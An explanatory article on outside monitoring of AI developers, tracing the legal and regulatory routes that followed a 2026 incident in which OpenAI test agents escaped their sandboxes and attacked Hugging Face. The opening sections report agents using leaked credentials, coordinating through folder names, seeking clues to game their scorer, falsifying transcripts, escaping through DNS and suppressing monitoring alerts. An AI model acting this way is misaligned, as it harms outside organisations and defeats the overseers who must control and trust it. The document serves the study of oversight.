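# External monitoring of AI developers after serious safety failures

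## What outside monitoring after an incident means

External monitoring of an AI developer means that, for a fixed period after a serious safety failure, an outsider checks whether the company is fixing what went wrong and reports to someone other than the company. Courts, prosecutors and regulators have long used similar monitoring in other industries. It became a practical question for AI in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to pursue a task over many steps, without a person directing each one.

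### The attack on Hugging Face

Accounts of the attack differ on dates, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 is the fullest record of them. The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a weakness in a piece of software and build a working attack on it. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model's code can reach. OpenAI had left off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model drove most of the intrusion.

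The sandboxes shared a weak point, an internal package store called Artifactory. OpenAI let agents reach it so that they could install software, and it could reach the internet. On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the public internet, and began leaving one another messages in its folder names. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

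METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

Any later judgement of the repairs depends partly on what the agents were trying to get. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. That group accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, however, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check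 how they had obtained them, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, gives much the same explanation as METR for many of the agents. A company that thought its agents were only looking for answers might restrict access to the answers and leave the broken tasks in place.

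Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system running on a model the company could not identify, and said the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged odd use of Artifactory credentials. Staff at the two companies compared notes on 20 July and found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Going by the dates in OpenAI's technical report, the 19 July alert arose independently, but OpenAI understood what it meant only through the exchange with Hugging Face.

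Earlier warning signs had not led to effective action. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which seems fair. Better software isolation alone would not have fixed this part of the failure, because the team making the decisions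 lacked information that another team had.

### Pauses, repairs and further escapes

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July they shut down another checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) from the same family, which they had since found. The lapse was small and OpenAI disclosed it, but outside checks exist to find this kind of omission.

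The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes, which makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Halting this stage made sense because OpenAI's review of past runs had found that complex cheating and probing of off-limits systems both increased during a run that contributed to the research model, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded them. On 26 August the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the general pause lasted two weeks and that the large run went ahead on 28 August.

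A second pause followed within a month. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that on 20 September an agent in a reinforcement learning run used DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to get around a block on internet access and communicate with an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the restart to 1 October, with the models now working from stored copies of web pages. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found several previously unknown flaws. One let agents in separate environments pass information through tiny differences in processor timing, without a network connection.

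OpenAI had listed stricter network isolation among its repairs 25 days before the DNS escape. Much of that work was unfinished when the escape happened, so the escape is only weak evidence against the plan and stronger evidence that someone has to keep checking which parts of a plan are in force.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California's complaint against OpenAI lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the targets. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. A loss of control is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, without a person directing it to. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)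 reports that the figure exceeds any that OpenAI had published. California says the company has told it little else, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how serious most of these incidents were.

Other developers have had the same trouble. Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) puts the number of organisations at three. KPBS reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they should not have. OpenAI has responded to the California lawsuit by saying that the state is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. That has some force as a complaint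 about fairness, but it is not an argument against outside monitoring. If anything, it is a reason to monitor the other developers too.

### The outsiders and their powers

Several kinds of outsider may enter an AI company after a serious safety failure, and press reports use their titles loosely. These outsiders differ in who sends them, how long they stay and whether the company has to obey them.

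An investigator finds out what happened and why, and then leaves. The Decoder reported METR's account of what this involves for AI. The investigator would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. The investigator would also have the harder task of tracing the behaviour back to particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

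A monitor is an outsider whom a court, a prosecutor, a regulator or the company itself appoints for a fixed period to check whether the company makes required changes, and who reports to someone other than the company. The appointing authority is whoever appoints the monitor and can remove it. The mandate is the written statement of what the monitor may examine, demand and decide. The monitorship is the whole arrangement, including access, reports and end date. Whom the monitor reports to matters more than whether the monitor is an outsider. For example, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the attack, but CrowdStrike was not a monitor because it was there to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

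An auditor tests a company against a stated standard at set times and gives an opinion. The leading developers promised to accept outside auditors in a non-binding accord they signed at the White House in the autumn of 2026. An embedded assessor works inside an AI company for weeks or months with agreed access to staff and systems. The companies call these assessors embedded evaluators, and Anthropic says its own would have access comparable to an employee's. If the standard omits the thing that went wrong, an auditor can still give the company a clean opinion. An embedded assessor is more likely to notice the problem, but can investigate it and publish the findings only as far as the agreement with the company allows.

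Courts can also appoint special masters and receivers. A special master finds facts or supervises compliance on the court's behalf. A receiver takes control of a business or its property and runs or preserves it under the court's supervision, which makes receivership the most intrusive of these arrangements.

| Role | Who appoints | How long | What the outsider can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The company, a regulator or a court | Days to months | No changes to the business; some public investigators can compel evidence |
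| Monitor | A court, prosecutor, regulator or the company | A fixed period, often years | Whatever the mandate grants, usually access and answers |
| Auditor | Usually the company, sometimes under a legal duty | Set times, often yearly | Nothing; the product is an opinion |
| Embedded assessor | The company | Weeks or months | Nothing beyond the agreed access |
| Special master | A judge | Until the judge ends the task | What the judge's order allows |
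| Receiver | A court | Until the court ends the receivership | Business decisions, in place of management |

A receiver in charge of the whole business could halt a training run as part of the job. Anyone else could do so only if the mandate or a court order gave them stop authority, which is the power to halt training, testing or release until the company meets a stated condition.

### How monitoring differs from testing before release

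Monitoring after an incident differs from the outside testing of AI models that was familiar before July 2026. A tester examines what a model might do, within a question settled in advance. For example, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not cover whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and release testing would have missed it because the model mainly responsible was one nobody planned to release.

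A monitor starts with evidence of a known failure. Much of that evidence is in transcripts, each of which records the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. The reasoning is the chain of thought, the text that a model generates as it works through a problem. One agent's chain of thought during the attack included the line "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", which is more direct evidence than any test result. Transcripts still need to be treated with care, because agents in the attack looked for ways to falsify theirs. METR judged that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs available to its own graders and monitoring systems. A monitor would want to know how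 those two findings fit together before relying on either.

Outside monitors could also check the remedy OpenAI has adopted. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider with access to the alert records could verify both rules in an afternoon or two. OpenAI's other commitments are less firm. It "is developing" tools to halt evaluations across the company, and monitoring all tool-using work is only a "goal". OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew the details of that attack, and the next one may be different.

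METR's investigation did not cover the repair plan. OpenAI's technical report names an internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the plan's reviewers. Both are part of OpenAI's own structure.

An incident also changes the company's legal position. A developer that submits a model for testing before release risks delay and some embarrassment. After an incident, anything it gives an outsider may end up in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it has engaged constructively. Whichever is right, a company being sued has reason to say less than it knows, and an outsider who depends on its goodwill will learn less.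 Legal exposure can also lead a company to accept a monitor it would otherwise refuse, if the alternative is a judgment against it.

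## How courts and prosecutors impose a monitor

After a serious safety failure, an American court can put a monitor in a company only if a plaintiff or prosecutor brings a case and then wins it, convinces the judge before trial that they will probably win, or gets the company to agree. The monitor is part of the remedy, so the legal claims determine much of what it may examine.

| Route | What someone must prove or agree | Who appoints | How the order is enforced |
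|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction after trial | The plaintiff proves a violation, usually as more likely than not, and a risk that it will recur | The judge | Contempt proceedings, plus penalties where a statute provides them |
| Preliminary injunction | The plaintiff shows that it will probably win and that waiting for trial would do serious harm | The judge | Contempt proceedings, usually only until the trial ends |
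| Consent decree or other settlement | Both sides agree; a consent decree also needs a judge's approval | Whoever the agreement names | Contempt for a consent decree; a new lawsuit for a private agreement |
| Criminal resolution | A conviction or guilty plea for probation; an agreement with prosecutors, usually with admitted facts, for a deferred prosecution | The judge for probation; the prosecutor and company for a deferred prosecution | The judge can resentence the company; the prosecutor can revive the charges |

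### California's claims against OpenAI

California's suit, in San Francisco Superior Court, makes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew of that access at the time,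 it would strengthen the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The misleading statements could cost it far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge in that case had counted violations by the number of misleading communications.

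The injunction California seeks against OpenAI matters more for monitoring than the money it seeks. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the state asked a judge to make the company change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Neither article mentions an outside monitor, nor does the IBTimes UK account. The monitoring systems would be OpenAI's own means of watching its models.

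An order limited to those systems would leave OpenAI checking its own compliance, and the state's allegations give reasons to worry about that. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. A judge who ordered better monitoring would need a way to check whether it worked.

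California can still ask for an external monitor. Its complaint seeks "other equitable relief", and once a defendant has answered the complaint, California judges may grant any relief that fits the case the plaintiff has made. The state would benefit from proposing a monitor early, with a draft mandate, because a judge is unlikely to design a monitorship unprompted.

Injunctions prevent future harm, so a California plaintiff must show that the violation is continuing or likely to recur. In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. A company that has already repaired the fault can argue that there is nothing left to enjoin. The DNS escape of 20 September weakens that argument because it came after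 OpenAI had announced its repairs. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The dispute over subpoenas

State officials began asking OpenAI for information soon after the attack. On 3 August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena, which it made public on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*), although IBTimes UK gives the date as October.

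The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI supplied only a few dozen redacted messages. When the subpoena became public, OpenAI said it would provide information about the incident and its response. Both accounts could be true, since a company can cooperate for months and still provide very little information.

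If the recipient of an investigative subpoena refuses to comply, California's Attorney General has to ask a court to compel an answer, and the recipient risks contempt only by defying the court's order. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. The state can demand documents and question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish refusals, in extreme cases by entering judgment against the party that refuses. The Attorney General is also inviting anyone with relevant information to come forward. This may matter as much as the formal demands, because KPBS reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

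Pretrial disclosure could produce much of what an investigator would look for. But it is a poor substitute for a monitor because it ends with the case, mostly concerns past events, and goes to opposing lawyers who are building an argument.

### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

Nuisance law developed to deal with problems such as foul smells, blocked roads and dangerous premises, and its application to software testing is new. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that a public nuisance must interfere with public rights both substantially and unreasonably. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and internet users.

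OpenAI could reply that the main victim was one company and that most of the harm the state fears has not happened. American courts have sometimes treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before any explosion, so risk alone can be enough to establish a nuisance. But the risk from gunpowder is easier to judge because its effects are well known. The state would have to show how likely agents are to escape again and what they could reach, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both points.

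Courts have recently disagreed about when companies are liable for nuisance over products they sold. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to clean up older houses, and the court told the trial judge to arrange for a receiver to manage it. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning in part that a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it.

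That reason would help California. OpenAI ran the tests, owned the models and could switch them off, so it controlled the source of the danger, unlike a paint or drug maker. On this point, a nuisance claim about testing looks stronger than one about a chatbot's effect on its users.

If the nuisance claim fails, the Unfair Competition Law can still support an injunction, but the remedy has to fit the violation. If the state proves only that OpenAI exaggerated the safety of its tests, a judge could order the company to correct its statements and might have someone check future ones, but a monitor with access to training runs would be hard to justify. To have an outsider examine the testing, the state needs to prove that the testing itself was unlawful, unfair, or a nuisance.

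### What a judge can order after trial

Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code lets courts make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver". The section does not mention monitors, but a judge who can put a receiver in charge of a business can presumably take the milder step of appointing someone to observe it, if the state shows that this is necessary. OpenAI would dispute that a monitor is necessary, probably by offering to have its own auditor report to the court.

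Federal courts have more detailed rules for the outsiders they appoint. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a special master with the parties' consent. Without consent, a master may hold hearings and make or recommend findings in a non-jury case only if an exceptional condition, an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages justifies it. A master may also handle matters before or after trial that no available judge can deal with effectively and in time. The appointing order must set out the master's duties, the limits on private conversations with the judge or the parties, the records to keep and how the master will be paid. If a party objects to the master's factual findings, the judge normally decides those facts afresh.

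In the San Francisco court, which Rule 53 does not bind, a judge can appoint a referee for limited tasks such as settling disputes over documents. California judges may still look to two federal appeals decisions from Washington, DC, because in both cases a judge had given an outsider too broad a role.

In *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), the government accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier consent decree by tying its web browser to Windows. The trial judge referred the dispute to a special master, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and asked him to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft objected, and the appeals court cancelled the reference. The judge had cited the complexity of the technology, but the court held that complexity was not an exceptional condition that could justify the reference. It reasoned that deciding whether Microsoft had broken the decree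 was the core of the judge's job. The court was much more willing to accept masters who help carry out a remedy after a judge has decided that question.

*Cobell v. Norton* (2003) concerned the Interior Department's mismanagement of money it held in trust for Native Americans. The judge appointed a court monitor to review the department's reforms and report on them. The department accepted this for the first year, then objected when the judge renewed the appointment. The appeals court ruled the renewal improper because the monitor had been investigating on his own initiative instead of resolving disputes that the parties brought to him, and had become "something like a party himself". The intrusion was also more delicate because the defendant was a federal agency, and the monitor was not enforcing a specific decree that the department had broken. A private company that had lost at trial would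 have a weaker objection.

The two decisions leave a judge who has found a violation fairly free to appoint a monitor to check compliance with a specific order. General authority to search an AI company for new dangers would be much harder to defend in court unless the company consented. This limitation matters for AI because the next failure may not resemble the last one. A monitor whose mandate covered only package stores and internet access might have missed agents passing information through processor timing.

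Judges who lack technical knowledge can rely on expert witnesses, as they routinely do in cases about medicines and bridges, and can appoint neutral experts of their own. It is harder for them to decide, month after month, whether a changing system complies with a fixed order. An order to maintain "adequate" safeguards is almost impossible to enforce, because a court can hold a company in contempt only for breaking a clear command. A workable order would set requirements that an outsider can check, such as that no agent in a training run can reach the live internet, and would let the parties return to court when the technology changes.

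Enforcement in a California court is also weaker than it sounds. The contempt statute caps the penalty for each act at a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. Under section 17207, an intentional violation of an unfair competition injunction carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Violating one term for a year would therefore cost OpenAI at most about $2.2 million, which would not deter it alone. OpenAI would worry more about the publicity and the chance that the judge would then appoint a receiver. Federal judges can impose daily fines large enough to hurt the company financially.

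An appeal can delay the monitor as well. In California, an appeal automatically suspends most injunctions that require a party to do something, but not those that forbid it to act. An order to admit a monitor would probably be suspended, while a ban on certain tests would stay in effect. A state worried about delay could therefore ask for an order that bans a given kind of test until a monitor is in place.

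### Florida's attempt to act before trial

A trial may be years away, so a plaintiff who wants an order sooner needs a preliminary injunction. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the defendants include five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The ten counts, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, mainly concern harm connected with ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the complaint describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with the chatbot.

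On 28 September Florida filed a motion to bar new models that lack independent safeguards and approval. Whoever was responsible for approval would have the authority to stop a new model, which most monitors lack.

To win a preliminary injunction in Florida, the state must show that it is substantially likely to succeed, that the harm would be irreparable, that no other remedy is adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is probably the easiest to argue after the Hugging Face attack. Connecting the order to the June complaint is harder, because the complaint predates the attack and centres on people who use a finished product. Florida would have to tie the danger of new models to its existing claims or add new claims. A judge would also want to know who gives the approval and by what standard. If the order left both to an outsider without guidance, OpenAI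 could argue that the judge had delegated the decision itself, which was the fault in *Microsoft*.

Section 501.207(3) of Florida's consumer law expressly allows a court to appoint a magistrate or receiver and to place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the same provision for the court's jurisdiction.

The order's geographic reach would be a bigger problem. Florida filed in Highlands County on the ground that its claims arose there. A Florida judge can restrict what OpenAI offers to people in Florida, and can give orders to a company over which the court has jurisdiction. But in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI would argue that training a model in California is for California to regulate. It could also comply with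 a narrow order by withholding a new model from Florida, while continuing to train models as before.

California has the better position here. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so the state's courts have full jurisdiction over the company, and an order about testing would govern decisions its managers make there. California law also gives public authorities an advantage before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government body seeks an injunction that a statute authorises and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The company can rebut that presumption by showing it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Pausing training for several months might cause such harm, but a monitor almost certainly would not, so the state would have an easier argument if it asked for the monitor first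 and the pause later.

### The other suits and the question of standing

Eight more state suits followed on 14 October. According to the Associated Press, the state suits allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. A monitor appointed on claims like these would review age checks and conversations about suicide, and would have no obvious reason to examine cyber evaluation records. Iowa's suit is an exception because it has a separate count on testing autonomous agents. If Iowa won on that count, a judge there could justify a wider mandate, subject to the same limits on reach as in Florida.

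On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued five developers. Their suit could put several companies under similar orders at once, an advantage over the states' cases against OpenAI. The obstacle is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a sufficient stake in the dispute. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, while a state attorney general need not show a personal loss.

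For a nonprofit, that loss may be the staff time it spends dealing with the problem. California's Supreme Court accepted this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so long as the organisation was pursuing its existing mission and did not spend the time merely to prepare its lawsuit. The US Supreme Court was stricter the next year in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, holding that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court by spending its own resources. A nonprofit that merely fears a future loss of control would struggle under either test. It would be much better placed if an agent had entered its own systems, and some of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified may have learned from the notices that they qualify.

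### Criminal cases

A criminal case can lead to a monitor in two ways, one of which is probation. After a conviction or guilty plea, a federal judge can put a company on probation for up to five years and make outside monitoring a condition, as happened to the California utility PG&E after a fatal gas explosion. If the company breaks the conditions, the judge can revoke the probation and impose a new sentence.

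Alternatively, prosecutors can use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges and agree to drop them later if the company meets certain conditions. Under Justice Department policies, these agreements often include a monitor, who answers chiefly to prosecutors. Two appeals courts have left judges little role in overseeing them. One ruled in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) that a judge may not reject such an agreement for being too lenient. The other held in a 2017 case involving the bank HSBC that a judge had no general power to supervise the agreement, and reversed an order to publish the monitor's report.

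Neither path fits a loss-of-control incident well. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to those who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A company's guilt normally depends on what its employees did and intended, and no employee told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody knew what the agents were doing and meant it to continue, or persuade a court to treat an agent's aim as the company's own. OpenAI staff missed warnings in May and June, but that looks more like carelessness than intent.

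A company's conduct after an incident may create more criminal risk than the incident did. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry by concealing a data breach. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement in which it admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach. California's complaint that OpenAI has stonewalled describes much less serious conduct. Slow or partial answers to a subpoena are usually a civil matter, while falsifying records to impede an investigation is a crime.

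### Why a settlement is the likeliest route

A settlement avoids most of the legal difficulties of the other routes. The plaintiff does not have to prove that testing can be a nuisance, and the limits in *Microsoft* and *Cobell* matter much less once the company has consented. The US Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent decree may give broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. A consent decree could therefore give a monitor a mandate to look for new dangers, if the company agrees to it.

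In November 2001, a little over three years after the appeals court cancelled Lessig's appointment, Microsoft settled the government's later antitrust case and accepted a committee of three software experts with access to its source code. Nuisance suits have ended in similar settlements. In 2021 the three largest American drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle opioid claims by states and local governments, many of them for public nuisance. The settlement included an independent monitor. Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

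OpenAI has settled with California's Attorney General before. California supervises charitable assets, so OpenAI needed the state not to object when it sought to restructure its business in 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) refers to a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations". The office said it had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and keep OpenAI in California. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), relaying POLITICO's reporting, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

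That committee can require OpenAI to hold back a model's release, so the 2025 agreement created a form of stop authority. But the committee is part of the organisation it reviews, and authority over releases would not have stopped a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Critics had other concerns about the arrangement. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance, and its adherence to the agreement, provided independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets.

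Both sides now have reasons to bargain. The coalition's letter refers to a planned public share offering, and investors dislike an open-ended claim that the company's method of developing its product is a nuisance. A trial could also make public the details of more than 80 losses of control. The state's legal theory is untested and the penalties it could win are modest, so it could well accept terms that OpenAI has largely adopted already and present them as a victory.

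A settlement is therefore the most likely way for OpenAI to get a monitor, though it could easily leave one out, as the 2025 agreement did. Its legal form would matter almost as much as its terms. If the parties ask the judge to enter the terms as a judgment, the state can return to the same court when a monitor reports a breach. Under a private agreement like the 2025 one, the state would have to file a new lawsuit. Neither of California's two current claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement.

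## How regulators and statutes require outside review

Some regulators can bring an outsider into a company without first winning a lawsuit. They may require an assessor as part of a settlement, send their own experts, or make the company commission and pay for a report. Under California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, developers must report incidents and officials then decide what to do, but the laws provide for none of these forms of outside review.

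| Power | What has to happen first | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission order | The company settles, or loses the case | The company, usually with the agency's approval | The programme that the order requires |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Documents prove insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The European Commission | The model, including its source code |
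| EU Digital Services Act, Article 75 | The Commission finds that a very large platform broke certain rules | The platform | The repairs that the platform has promised |
| British skilled-person review | The regulator wants an expert report | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | Whatever the regulator specifies |

### The Federal Trade Commission's assessors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not license or inspect AI developers. Most of its cases end in a settlement that becomes an order. An order on privacy or data security typically lasts 20 years. The company must run a programme to protect the data and pay an outside assessor to examine the programme every two years. The assessor's role is somewhere between a monitor's and an auditor's. The order also makes a second offence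 much more expensive, because the FTC can generally seek civil penalties for breaking an order but not for a first unfair or deceptive act.

In 2012, the FTC ordered Facebook to get outside assessments of its privacy practices, after accusing it of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. It had to send the FTC the first assessment but could keep later ones on file until the agency asked for them.

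In 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who installed it and about their friends who had not. Its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2015, which included the quiz's data collection, and found them effective. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, and PwC's next assessment, which covered that period, was also favourable. PwC had started from management's statement about the privacy programme and tested the controls that Facebook listed. An assessor using this method can confirm that a company follows its procedures without discovering that they fail to stop a serious misuse.

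In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and to accept a stricter one. The court's *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal* describes the fine as by far the largest the United States had won on the FTC's behalf. The new order changed how the assessor works. According to the FTC, the assessor must base assessments on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. The law firm Hunton adds that assessments may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Hunton also says Facebook must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and give the record to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

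Facebook still chooses the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, according to a JD Supra analysis of the order. To keep management from controlling the relationship, the order created a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC's fact sheet says the committee must meet the assessor every quarter without management present, and can remove the assessor only with the agency's approval. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must also certify compliance each quarter. The FTC majority's statement defending the settlement (FTC, 2019) noted that a false certificate would expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

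The changes seem to have helped by giving the FTC findings it could act on, which PwC's favourable opinions had not done. In 2023 the agency said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, and it proposed tightening the order again. Meta, as the company was by then called, disputed the agency's case.

The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned an AI system, the facial recognition that the company used to flag suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers whom the system had matched wrongly. The FTC (2023) charged Rite Aid with using the technology unfairly and with failing to run the security programme that a 2010 order required. The terms include a five-year ban on facial recognition and a duty to report within 72 hours any data breach affecting more than 500 people (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*,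 2023).

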